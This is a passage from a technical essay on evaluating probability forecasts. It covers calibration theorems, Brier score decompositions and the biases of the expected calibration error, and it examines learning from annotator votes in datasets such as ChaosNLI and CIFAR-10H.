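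The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, accepts the theorem but finds it less worrying. He says coherence is a mild requirement that even someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no others can satisfy. It also requires forecasters to decide in advance how they would respond to every possible record, so a bad record gives them no new reason to change the plan. Kadane adds that nobody could do this in practice.

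The forecaster who was unsure about the mix of coins supports Kadane's point. She went from forecasting 0.58 after a head to forecasting 0.42, but this was ordinary Bayesian learning rather than recalibration, because she had allowed for both mixes from the start. Dawid shows more generally that if the forecaster's model includes the true distribution and the prior doesn't exclude it, then under mild conditions the forecasts approach the true probabilities and will be calibrated. His worry still applies to possibilities that nobody thought to include.

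Simple calibration may not reveal such an omission. Dawid imagines a forecaster who assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, whatever the weather was the day before. If the forecaster starts by treating every value of that chance as equally likely, the forecast after r rainy days out of n is (r + 1)/(n + 2), so 30 rainy days in 100 give a forecast of 31/102, or about 30%. As long as the share of rainy days approaches a fixed value, these forecasts will be calibrated, even if rain tends to come in long spells. To detect the spells, a judge has to look separately at the days that follow rain.

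In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid uses the theorem more constructively, to treat calibration as a minimal "sanity check". Forecasters are certain that they will be calibrated, so a clear failure discredits their whole distribution by their own standards. Someone who judges by the posterior therefore has a reason to care about outcomes, because they can see from them that the forecaster's probabilities have failed without knowing the right posterior.

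### No prior guarantees calibration

Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some coherent prior could guarantee calibration whatever the weather. Oakes ruled this out in a one-page proof. Take any prior and let the true probability of rain depend on its forecast x as follows:

- if x is at most 1/2, the probability of rain is x + 1/2;
- if x is more than 1/2, the probability of rain is 1 − x.

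After a forecast of 30%, for example, the probability of rain is 80%. No forecast x equals the probability of rain that it leads to, so if any forecast is repeated often enough under the prior, the frequency of rain after it will differ from the forecast.

The forecaster can reply that such weather has probability 0, but that is the forecaster's own estimate, and the question was whether it can be trusted. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) argues that failure is the normal case, using a topological sense of "typical". This is compatible with the forecaster's claim, because a set of sequences can have probability 1 and still be topologically rare. With a fair coin, for example, the sequences in which the share of heads settles at one half have probability 1 but are topologically rare. Few people would stop expecting about half heads for that reason, so the topological result alone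 is weak evidence that real forecasters will fail.

*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) points out that sequential forecasts can be well calibrated even if no single coherent distribution lies behind them. Weather forecasters who hedge, for example, can be calibrated without having any beliefs about the weather.

### Can frequencies justify the laws of probability?

Van Fraassen tried to use calibration to explain why credences should obey the laws of probability. He compared a credence with a decision to go to the theatre. Whether the decision turns out well depends on the performance, but a decision that could not have turned out well was unreasonable from the start. Credences turn out well if they are calibrated, so a reasonable set of credences must at least be capable of calibration.

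Suppose someone reads in an almanac that one day in five has rain or snow, and gives today a 1/5 probability of precipitation. The person then sees a cold, grey December sky and gives snow a probability of 1/3. Any group of days has at least as many with precipitation as with snow, so if the person gives these same two probabilities for every day in a group, at least one must differ from the true share by 1/15 or more. Van Fraassen proves that credences can come arbitrarily close to calibration, in some imaginable group of similar cases, if and only if they obey the laws of probability.

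The definition of "similar" matters because irrelevant cases can hide a mistake. Someone who gives rain and no rain a probability of 1/6 each can add a thousand correct forecasts of 1/6 about a fair die, and the combined record will look good. Van Fraassen therefore counts an added case as similar only if the person would give it the same probabilities as the original case on every question asked about the original.

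He notes that Abner Shimony had presented similar results in a 1978 lecture, and Shimony published his own derivation in 1988. Joyce describes both as attempts to base the laws of probability on rules for estimating relative frequencies. If a credence of 0.3 in rain is an estimate that 30% of similar days are rainy, the matching estimate for dry days must be 70%.

These arguments support coherence but do not show which coherent credences to have. The forecaster who wrongly assumes equal numbers of both coins satisfies van Fraassen's condition, because a box with equal numbers could have existed. Teddy Seidenfeld made a related objection in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985). Every coherent forecaster who gets feedback is already sure of being calibrated in the long run, so the prospect of calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another.

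Seidenfeld also warned against recalibrating people from surveys without considering how the questions are connected. A hundred forecasts of 0.68 about the same toss will all come true or all fail, so their success rate gives almost no evidence about whether 0.68 was right.

He argued that, in the short run, calibration encourages forecasters to ignore evidence. Suppose the judge will compute the ECE from the next toss of just two coins, one of which landed heads on its first toss and the other tails. Honest forecasts of 0.68 and 0.32 for heads go into separate bins, and the expected ECE is 0.435. If the forecaster says 0.5 for both, the errors have a 56% chance of cancelling exactly, and the expected ECE falls to 0.218. The forecaster therefore does better by ignoring the first tosses. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score removes this incentive.

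## Whether the target changes which forecaster scores best

A judge can use the Brier score's squared difference to compare a forecast with the posterior, the chance or the realisation. The penalties differ, but if the forecasters all have the same evidence, the ranking is the same on average whichever target the judge uses. The ranking can change if the judge uses an improper penalty, rounds the labels to 0 or 1, or measures only calibration.

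### The Brier score in three parts

Suppose a forecaster reports f when the evidence supports a posterior p. The event has a chance c, which the evidence doesn't reveal, so p is the average of the values that c might have. For any one value of c, the expected Brier penalty is (f − c)² + c(1 − c), as in the comparison of Steph's credences. To average this over the possible chances, write f − c as (f − p) + (p − c) and square it:

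(f − c)² = (f − p)² + 2(f − p)(p − c) + (p − c)².

The evidence fixes f and p, and c averages p, so the middle term averages 0. This leaves

expected Brier score = (f − p)² + Var(c) + E[c(1 − c)].

Only the first term, the forecaster's own error, depends on the forecast. The second is the variance of the chance given the evidence, and reflects what the forecaster could not know about the chance. The third is the average of c(1 − c), and reflects luck in the outcome.

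In the coin box, after one head, the chance c is 0.8 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 with probability 0.2. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.12² + 0.2 × 0.48² = 0.0576, and c(1 − c) is 0.16 for both kinds of coin. The expected score of a 0.68 forecast is 0 + 0.0576 + 0.16 = 0.2176. A judge who uses the posterior counts only the first term, a judge who uses the chance counts the first two, and a judge who uses the realisation counts all three.

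| Forecast after one head | Average squared distance from posterior | From chance | From realisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0324 | 0.0900 | 0.2500 |
| 0.68 | 0 | 0.0576 | 0.2176 |
| 0.8 | 0.0144 | 0.0720 | 0.2320 |

The forecast of 0.8 does worse than 0.68 by 0.0144 in every column.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* gives this split as an average over a population. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) prove it for a single case and for a family of penalties that includes the logarithmic score. Under that score, the 0.8 forecast scores 0.040 worse whichever target the judge uses. Wizgall and colleagues object to measuring a model's uncertainty only by its distance from the truth, because a model with little data can match the truth by luck, as the 0.8 forecast does with four coins in five.

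The choice of target affects how many coins it takes to identify the better forecaster. On a single coin, a judge who uses the chance will prefer the 0.8 forecast 80% of the time, one who uses the realisation will prefer it 68% of the time, and one who uses the posterior will never prefer it. The average score difference of 0.0144 reaches twice its standard error after 64 coins with chances and about 240 with realisations.

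Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, prove that outcomes can stand in for unknown probabilities in this way over a long series, even if earlier outcomes influence later forecasts. The squared distance (p − f)² equals p² − 2pf + f². The p² term is the same for every forecaster, so it cancels when a judge compares two of them. The rest is linear in p, so replacing p with an outcome that averages p doesn't change the expected difference. A judge can therefore tell from two forecasters' scores on outcomes which of them is closer to the true probabilities, and by how much, without knowing those probabilities.

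As with calibration, the equivalence fails if a forecaster has information that the posterior leaves out. If a forecaster reads the secret mark on each coin, f varies with c, so the middle term in the derivation no longer averages 0.

### Absolute error

The absolute difference is an improper penalty, as the coin example showed, and under it the ranking depends on the target. Suppose the posterior is 0.51. The expected absolute errors on the outcome are

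forecast 0.51: 0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.500,

forecast 0.99: 0.51 × 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.490.

A judge who measures absolute distance from the outcome will therefore prefer 0.99 on average, while one who measures absolute distance from the posterior will prefer 0.51. A judge who squares the distance from the outcome will correctly prefer 0.51, because its expected Brier score is 0.250, lower than the 0.480 for 0.99. Lai and colleagues explain that outcomes can't replace probabilities when the measure is |p − f|, the absolute distance between the probability p and the forecast f, because no function linear in p ranks forecasts in the same way.

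Absolute error and the Brier score are easy to confuse because they have the same expected value when forecasters are honest. If everyone reports the posterior p, the expected absolute error is 2p(1 − p), and so is the expected value of Brier's original score, which counts both "rain" and "no rain". *Properization* (2018) mentions this match between absolute error, which is improper, and the Brier score, which is proper.

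Leznik compares forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 to argue that the ECE favours overconfident models. This is true when there is only one case, because the ECE of a single forecast is its absolute error. But if two cases, each with a true probability of 0.51, fall into the same bin, the expected ECE is 0.255 for the forecast of 0.51 and 0.485 for the forecast of 0.99. As more cases arrive, the expected ECE tends to 0 for the forecast of 0.51 and to 0.48 for the forecast of 0.99.

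The problem does arise in large samples if every forecast is in its own bin. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, imagine cases whose true probabilities are all different and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If the judge bins only identical forecasts together, each of an honest forecaster's bins has one case, and the forecaster's ECE is at least 1/3 however many cases there are. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE close to 0.

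### Sampled and thresholded labels

Sampling and thresholding both turn a probability of 0.68 into a label of 0 or 1. Sampling gives a 1 with probability 0.68, as tossing the coin does. Thresholding gives a 1 whenever the probability is above one half. For 1,000 coins that have each landed heads once, sampling gives about 680 ones and thresholding gives 1,000.

A sampled label is a noisy measurement of the posterior, and the noise averages out over many cases. Thresholding removes the noise but changes the target from 0.68 to 1, an error that more cases don't correct. A proper scoring rule doesn't correct it either, because the forecaster scores best by reporting the probability of the label, which is now 1. Against thresholded labels, the Brier penalty is 0.1024 for a forecast of 0.68, 0.04 for 0.8 and 0 for 1.

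A majority vote is a milder form of thresholding. Suppose 70% of radiologists would call a certain scan malignant. If a hospital asks one of them at random, the label is "malignant" with probability 0.7. If it asks three and goes with the majority, the probability is 0.784, and with eleven it is 0.922. As the hospital asks more radiologists, the probability approaches 1, which is the result of rounding 0.7.

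Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, studied how combining annotators' labels by majority vote affects a model trained on them. In their basic model, each annotator labels a case independently, with a probability given by a logistic curve. A logistic model trained on every individual label recovers the true probabilities as the data grow. One trained on majority votes instead recovers the probability that a majority of annotators would choose a label. Its coefficients are too large by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of annotators, so adding annotators makes it more overconfident. However, majority votes are more reliable for finding the boundary between the two classes if the analyst has the wrong model of how annotators behave.

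One dataset can contain both kinds of label. Cheng and colleagues mention a collection of skin-lesion images in which biopsies confirm the malignant cases but a consensus of physicians decides which are benign. The published labels don't record how much the physicians disagreed.

### Leznik's experiments

Leznik ran four experiments to compare the ECE with the SMECE, which puts the average posterior in each bin in the place of the share of events. In each one, a case is a number x, drawn evenly between −3 and 3, that represents the evidence. The two classes are equally common and have normal distributions with the same variance s² and with means μ and −μ. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of the positive class is

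σ(kx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kx)), where k = 2μ/s².

A large k means that the classes are far apart and most posteriors are close to 0 or 1. The five forecasters, all of them models, were:

- A, which reports the posterior, σ(kx);
- B, which is overconfident and reports σ(3kx);
- C, which is underconfident and reports σ(0.4kx);
- D, which adds 0.15 to the posterior, up to a maximum of 1;
- E, which reports a random number between 0 and 1.

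For example, with k = 2 and x = 0.5, A reports 0.73, B 0.95, C 0.60 and D 0.88. Leznik sorted the forecasts into ten bins of equal width.

The first experiment used k = 2 and 5,000 cases. A had a SMECE of exactly 0, but B ranked first on ECE, with 0.040 to A's 0.116.

The second experiment varied k from 0.5 to 50. At k = 0.5, where the evidence is weakest, A's ECE was 0.329, worse than the random forecaster's 0.256. A's ECE fell to 0.004 at k = 50, but B's was lower at every value of k.

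In the third experiment, Leznik generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases for each k and checked all ten pairs of forecasters against the ranking the design was meant to produce. With k = 0.5, the SMECE ordered 90% of pairs as expected and the ECE only 40%. With k = 2, the ECE ranked B ahead of A in all 1,000 datasets.

The fourth experiment tested whether more data would help. Leznik kept k at 2, varied the number of cases from 500 to 10,000, and repeated each setting 500 times. A's average ECE was 0.115 at every sample size, while its standard deviation fell from 0.0062 to 0.0013. Leznik concludes that more data makes ECE's result more precise but still wrong.

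### The same experiments with sampled outcomes

All of these ECE figures come from thresholded labels, which equal 1 whenever x is 0 or more. Leznik describes the outcome as a draw from the posterior when setting up the simulation, but explains the results by thresholded labels. Calculation confirms that Leznik used thresholded labels.

Take a forecaster who reports σ(ax) for some number a. With thresholded labels, every case with a forecast above 0.5 has label 1, and every case with a forecast below 0.5 has label 0. Since 0.5 is also the edge of a bin, no bin contains both labels, and the ECE is just the average distance between forecast and label. The negative half of the range mirrors the positive half, so

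ECE = (1/3) ∫₀³ (1 − σ(ax)) dx = (ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−3a))) / (3a).

For A, a is 2, and the formula gives (ln 2 − ln(1 + e⁻⁶)) / 6 = 0.1151. It gives 0.0385 for B, where a is 6, and 0.2526 for C, where a is 0.8. These values match Leznik's averages for 10,000 cases to four decimal places.

The formula also shows why B beat A. The ECE falls towards 0 as a grows, so a forecaster who only ever says 0 or 1 does best on this test. B also has the better Brier score on these labels, 0.011 against 0.032 for A. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the fault is in the labels.

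Now suppose each label is 1 with probability σ(2x), as it would be if it recorded an event. A's forecasts then match the frequency of events, so its ECE comes only from sampling noise. In each bin, the share of events differs from the average forecast by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. Adding up the ten bins gives an expected ECE of about 0.73/√n for n cases, which is 0.032 for 500 cases, 0.010 for 5,000 and 0.007 for 10,000. B's forecasts are further from one half than the frequencies are, so its ECE tends to 0.1151 − 0.0385 = 0.0766 as n grows, which is also its SMECE. With 5,000 cases B's ECE is about 0.077, so B now does much worse than A.

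The result for k = 0.5 changes even more. With sampled outcomes and 5,000 cases, A's expected ECE is about 0.014, whereas Leznik reported an ECE of 0.329, which was worse than that of random numbers.

Leznik's paper is inconsistent on this point. Leznik accepts in the introduction that the ECE of a forecaster who reports the posterior tends to 0 if the outcomes are draws from that posterior, but later denies this, claiming that the gap between a probabilistic label and a binary outcome "does not shrink with sample size". This gap is the average distance between the posterior and the frequency of events among cases with that posterior. If the events occur with the posterior probability, the two are equal and the gap is 0. Leznik repeats the mistake in the discussion of limitations by stating that the argument holds whenever the outcome is a realisation of the posterior.

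Leznik proves that the ECE of a model that matches the posterior generally stays above 0 if the labels are thresholded. This is a good reason not to test probabilities against rounded labels, but it doesn't make biopsies less trustworthy, because a biopsy records what happened and doesn't round a probability.

### Noise in the ECE

With sampled outcomes, A still has an expected ECE of 0.010 after 5,000 cases, although its forecasts are perfect. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) attributes this kind of bias to the absolute value in the formula. The share of events in a bin almost never exactly equals the average forecast, and a miss in either direction adds to the total. The overestimate can also vary between models. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compared several calibration measures and found that the upward bias grows as the true error shrinks, so it is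 a particular problem for the best-calibrated models.

The noise can even reverse a ranking. A forecaster who says 0.5 for every case in Leznik's simulation uses only one bin and has an expected ECE of about 0.4/√n, where n is the number of cases. With 5,000 cases this is 0.006, which is lower, and so better, than A's 0.010.

Hartline and colleagues prove that in any sample, not just on average, a forecaster who replaces every forecast with the average of them all gets the same ECE or a lower one. Let r be a forecast and y its outcome. The ECE is the sum over the bins of |Σ(r − y)|, divided by the number of forecasts. If all the forecasts are equal, there is only one bin, so positive and negative errors that would otherwise be in different bins can cancel before the judge takes the absolute value. The incentive to ignore evidence, which Seidenfeld described for short records, therefore exists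 in samples of any size.

More bins make this worse, because an honest forecaster's noise grows with the square root of the number of bins, while a constant forecaster still uses only one bin (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*). With 100 bins instead of ten, A's expected ECE rises to about 0.032, while the constant forecaster's stays at 0.006. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues with image classifiers, changing the number of bins from 5 to 2,000 reversed the relationship between the usual calibration error and predictive quality.

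Squaring solves the problem if the judge adds up r − y within each bin before squaring, then adds the squares and divides by n². Lu and colleagues show that the expected result has two parts. One is the same calculation with true probabilities in place of outcomes, and is 0 for an honest forecaster. The other is the average of p(1 − p), divided by n, and is the same for every forecaster, so nobody can expect to gain by misreporting. Hartline and colleagues recommend a version with two bins and a randomly chosen boundary. In Leznik's simulation with 5,000 sampled outcomes, it gives A an expected error of 0.000017 and the constant forecaster 0.00005.

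These results are for forecasters who report all their probabilities before seeing any outcomes. A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can offset earlier calibration errors by misreporting later probabilities. Suppose someone correctly says 50% on 50 days and it rains on 27 of them. On four later days it is certain to stay dry, but the forecaster says 50% again. It has now rained on 27 of the 54 days given a 50% forecast, which is exactly half. If the forecaster is right about all the remaining days, the ECE is 0, whereas honest forecasts would have left it above 0. Misreporting adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the total Brier penalty, so a judge who uses the Brier score will not reward it. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no calibration measure that distinguishes good calibration from bad in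 the long run can completely remove this incentive.

### Calibration and refinement

The squared measures rank A above the constant forecaster, but both forecasters' errors tend to 0 as the sample grows because both are calibrated. A judge needs the other part of the Brier score to distinguish them in a large sample.

Suppose the event occurs in a share o of the cases with forecast f. The average Brier penalty for those cases is

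(f − o)² + o(1 − o).

This is the formula at the start of the section, with an observed share in place of a chance. Averaged over all forecasts, the first term is the *calibration* score and the second is the *refinement* score. The refinement score is low if the forecaster separates cases in which the event usually happens from cases in which it usually doesn't. Foster and Hart trace the split to work by Sanders (1963), Murphy (1972), and DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), and show that every proper scoring rule has a similar one.

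This explains why the exaggerating forecaster in the coin example beats the one who always says 0.5. The exaggerating forecaster has a worse calibration score (0.0144 against 0) but a larger advantage in refinement (0.2176 against 0.25), because readers can still tell from the forecasts how the first toss landed.

A judge who knows the posteriors can split refinement further. Among cases with the same forecast, the share of events is the average posterior, but individual posteriors can vary around it. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call the part of the score that comes from this variation the *grouping loss*. In their example, a cancer test gives a group of people a risk of 60%, and 60% of them have cancer. But the group could be made up of one half in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The test would be calibrated, but its forecast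 would differ from each person's posterior by 0.4, giving a grouping loss of 0.4² = 0.16.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* adds the chance to the decomposition, which splits the score into four parts. Below are the parts for four ways of forecasting the second toss of a coin from the box, averaged over coins whose first toss was heads and those whose first toss was tails.

| Forecasts | Calibration | Grouping | Unknown chance | Luck | Brier score |
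|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 after heads, 0.32 after tails | 0 | 0 | 0.0576 | 0.16 | 0.2176 |
| 0.8 after heads, 0.2 after tails | 0.0144 | 0 | 0.0576 | 0.16 | 0.2320 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.0324 | 0.0576 | 0.16 | 0.2500 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.0100 | 0.0324 | 0.0576 | 0.16 | 0.2600 |

The first two columns add up to the average squared distance from the posterior. A judge who measures only calibration sees only the first. Adjusting the forecasts can remove the error in the first column but not the second. Someone who learns that 68% of the 0.8 forecasts come true can remove the calibration error by replacing 0.8 with 0.68. Someone who always says 0.5 can't improve this way, because the forecasts contain no information about the first toss.

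Judges who don't know the posteriors can't calculate the grouping loss exactly, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a lower bound for it. They group cases with similar forecasts by their features and compare how often the event occurs in each group. If a model says 0.7 for two equally large groups, and the event occurs in 60% of one and 80% of the other, the grouping loss is at least 0.1² = 0.01. The full method also corrects for sampling noise and for differences between forecasts in the same bin. They found grouping loss in neural networks for images and text, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

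Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration measures should have no part in choosing the better of two models, and should only help developers check whether a model's probabilities need adjusting. This advice applies equally when the judge has posteriors instead of outcomes, because the SMECE is also a calibration measure.

A constant forecaster can get a perfect SMECE, as in the coin example, but Leznik did not test one. In the simulation with k = 2, the posteriors average one half, so a forecaster who always says 0.5 has a SMECE of about 0.005 with 5,000 cases, and it tends to 0 as cases are added. Yet most of the posteriors are far from one half. Their average squared distance from it is

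0.25 − (σ(6) − σ(−6)) / 12 = 0.25 − 0.083 = 0.167.

The 0.083 is the average of p(1 − p), and is also A's expected Brier score on sampled outcomes.

| Expected value with k = 2 and 5,000 cases | A (posterior) | B (overconfident) | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, thresholded labels | 0.115 | 0.039 | 0.006 |
| ECE, sampled outcomes | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.006 |
| SMECE | 0 | 0.077 | 0.005 |
| Brier score, sampled outcomes | 0.083 | 0.095 | 0.250 |
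| Mean squared distance from posterior | 0 | 0.012 | 0.167 |

By SMECE, the constant forecaster looks almost as good as A and far better than B. Case by case, B is much closer to the posterior. The last two rows give the same ranking and differ by 0.083 in every column, as the three-part formula predicts. (Here the posterior is also the chance, so the variance term is 0.)

Someone who knows the posterior for each case should therefore compare each forecast with its posterior. This doesn't require bins, which are necessary with outcomes because a single 0 or 1 contains so little information about a probability.

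In Leznik's third experiment, with k = 2, both the ECE and the SMECE ranked forecaster D, which adds 0.15 to the posterior, above the underconfident forecaster C in every dataset. Compared case by case, D was the better forecaster, because its mean squared distance from the posterior is 0.016 and C's is 0.021. Leznik had wrongly expected C to rank higher, and attributed the result to the two having similar overall errors.

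## Labels on which human judges disagree

Leznik's thresholded labels came from a simulation, but many real datasets contain the same kind of label. To label a photograph or a sentence, researchers often ask several people and keep only the majority's answer. If 70% say "cat" and 30% say "dog", the dataset records "cat", just as it would if everyone had agreed.

A few datasets keep every vote. CIFAR-10H has about 51 votes on each of 10,000 low-resolution photographs, which people sorted into ten classes of animals and vehicles. ChaosNLI has 100 votes on each of several thousand short language problems, chosen from those that had already split a smaller group of annotators. In most of the problems, annotators read two texts and decide whether the first makes the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Given "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom", 35 people thought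 that "The woman is sewing" was definitely correct, 34 thought it definitely incorrect, and 31 chose neither.

### A perfect model with a poor score

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, objected to testing calibration against the majority's answer when human judges disagree. When there are more than two labels, researchers usually compute the expected calibration error (ECE) by comparing the model's *confidence*, the probability it gives to its top label, with how often that label is correct. Here, "correct" means matching the majority's answer.

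A model that reports the exact vote shares for every item always picks the majority label, so it is counted as correct every time, but its confidence on a 70/30 item is only 0.7. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 1 minus its average confidence, which is the average share of annotators who disagreed with the majority. On the part of ChaosNLI that Baan and colleagues used, this was 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model they trained for the task, had a lower ECE of 0.14, although it matched the majority on only 74% of items.

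They proposed three measures that compare the model with the votes on each item:

- the difference in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model or the annotators spread their probability over the labels;
- whether the model ranks the labels in the same order as the annotators do;
- *DistCE*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares.

A model that assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to an item on which judges split 70/30 has a DistCE of 0.2. A model that gives the judges' exact shares scores perfectly on all three measures.

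Baan and colleagues call DistCE a proper scoring rule, which is true only if the judge knows the full distribution. With one vote per item, DistCE is an absolute error and rewards exaggeration, as in the coin example.

### Temperature scaling

Engineers often adjust a finished model with *temperature scaling*. A classifier computes a score z for each label, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T, the temperature:

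P(label k) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A temperature T above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. With two labels, T = 2 turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 3 to 1, so a forecast of 0.90 becomes 0.75. Changing T never changes the top label. Engineers usually choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on a *calibration set*, which consists of labelled cases held out from training.

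When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, its ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer items had very large errors, but fewer also had almost no error.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that temperature scaling can even worsen calibration. They generated points in three clusters. Annotators always give the first cluster label 0 and the third label 2, but they split 70/30 between labels 1 and 2 on the middle cluster, so the majority label there is always 1. They trained a small neural network on the majority labels and adjusted it in three ways, again using majority labels. They computed the ECE twice, once against majority labels and once against votes drawn at random from the annotator distribution.

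| Adjustment | Error against majority labels | Error against sampled votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling (a weight and an offset for each label) | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning (a new probability for each bin) | 1.32% | 9.65% |

The network was slightly underconfident about the majority labels, so the best temperature was 0.62, which would turn a two-label forecast of 0.90 into 0.97. The added confidence was appropriate for the outer clusters, where annotators all agree, but it moved forecasts for the middle cluster further from the correct value of 0.70. If the clusters are equally large, a model that assigns probability 1 to the majority label everywhere will match 90% of sampled votes. Its 10% error is close to the result of all three adjustments.

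Ambiguous items have this effect because of the scoring formula. Suppose the model gives the majority label a probability f above 0.5. Against the majority label, the logarithmic penalty is −ln f, which keeps falling as the temperature T falls. Against a 70/30 vote split, the penalty is −0.7 ln f − 0.3 ln(1 − f), which is lowest at f = 0.7. If the model's original probability is 0.90, it takes a temperature of ln 9 / ln(7/3) ≈ 2.6 to bring f down to 0.7. So when the original probability is above 0.7, lowering the temperature reduces the penalty on a 70/30 item under majority labels, while raising it until f reaches 0.7 reduces the penalty under vote shares.

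### Results on four benchmarks

Tao and colleagues then tested two models on each of four datasets. CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI have real votes. ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST contain skin images but no public record of individual doctors' opinions, so they simulated nine dermatologists per image for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST. The table gives the error against sampled votes.

| Dataset and model | Unadjusted | T from majority labels | T from all votes | T from one random vote per item |
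|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% | 1.45% |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.85% | 0.81% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% | 2.82% |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.45% | 3.20% |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.87% | 18.72% | 9.76% | 10.09% |
| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | 21.28% | 17.04% | 7.10% | 7.47% |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.56% | 22.25% | 5.13% | 5.07% |
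| DermaMNIST, ViT-S/16 | 37.55% | 24.65% | 3.29% | 3.28% |

Majority labels improved the models here, unlike in the three-cluster example, because the models started out very overconfident. But the temperatures fitted to majority labels were too low. For the first model in the table, the majority labels gave T = 2.03 and the full set of votes gave 3.18.

The last column is the most useful for anyone planning to collect labels. In every row, one randomly chosen vote per item came within 0.4 percentage points of the full distribution and did far better than the majority of all the votes. Each random vote is sampled from the full distribution, so its expected logarithmic penalty equals the penalty against that distribution. The sampling noise is harmless here because the engineer uses thousands of votes to estimate one number, the temperature. In repeated runs with the first model, the temperature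 estimated from single votes averaged 3.17, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

A more flexible adjustment doesn't make up for fitting to majority labels instead of all the votes. Dirichlet calibration, which fits a matrix of weights, did worse than temperature scaling in seven of the eight rows when Tao and colleagues fitted it to majority labels. When they fitted it to all the votes, its error was 55% to 87% lower than that of ordinary temperature scaling.

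They also found a partial remedy for datasets that keep only the majority label. It mixes each label with a uniform distribution, in an amount based on the average probability the model gives to the other labels. This cut the error by 9% to 77%. The gain was smallest for the second ISIC model, whose probabilities were a poor guide to how much the simulated dermatologists disagreed.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) also finds that adjusting a finished model can recover much of the annotator distribution. The data are comments that five people each rated for the severity of cyberbullying. An adjustment fitted to the ratings cut a model's Brier score, measured against those ratings, from 0.294 to 0.144, and one fitted only to majority labels cut it to 0.164.

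Five ratings are only a sample of what the whole pool of annotators thinks, so even a perfect model can't match them exactly. But as with single outcomes, this sampling noise adds the same amount to every forecast's expected squared error, so an evaluator can still use the Brier score to rank models even when each item has few votes.

### How many votes to collect

One vote per item may not be enough to train a network from scratch, because a network with millions of parameters can memorise individual labels. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained a network on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10H in several ways. One version learned from vote shares. Another learned from single votes, with a new one drawn at random for each image before every pass through the data. These two methods have the same expected penalty, and their logarithmic scores against the annotators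 were close, at 0.510 and 0.505. Training on majority labels gave a worse score of 0.728.

Redrawing the votes was important. In a separate test, the score was 0.503 when Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew new votes on every pass, but 0.669 when they kept each draw for 50 passes.

They also simulated datasets with 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image. This time, three ways of delivering single labels beat shares at all four sizes. With five votes, for example, random draws scored 0.560 and shares 0.586. But each comparison used only five training runs, too few for any difference to remain significant after correction for twelve comparisons. Shares based on 50 simulated votes also scored 0.563, much worse than the 0.510 from the full record of about 51 votes, so differences between experiments can be larger than the advantage of single labels.

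In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) found that the number of votes per item a model needs depends on what the model is for. Kohli trained models on between 3 and 100 votes per item from ChaosNLI and tested them on two measures. The first was KL divergence, the extra logarithmic penalty for using the model's probabilities instead of the annotators'. The second was how well the model's entropy tracked the annotators' entropy from item to item, which shows whether the model can tell ambiguous items from clear ones. The table shows what share of the total improvement over majority labels each number of votes achieved.

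| Votes per item | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About ten votes are therefore enough to match the distribution fairly well, but a developer who wants to send the most disputed items to a human reviewer may need 20 to 50. A smaller experiment on the safety of chatbot conversations showed the same pattern. Making every label equally uncertain reduced the KL divergence but did not substitute for votes, since the entropy correlation stayed below 0.49, compared with 0.64 for models trained on all the votes.

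The ECE against majority labels was again lower for the wrong model. It was 0.036 for the model trained on majority labels and 0.098 for the one trained on votes, although the model trained on votes was closer to the annotators on every measure that used the full distribution of their votes.

### Are the votes the truth?

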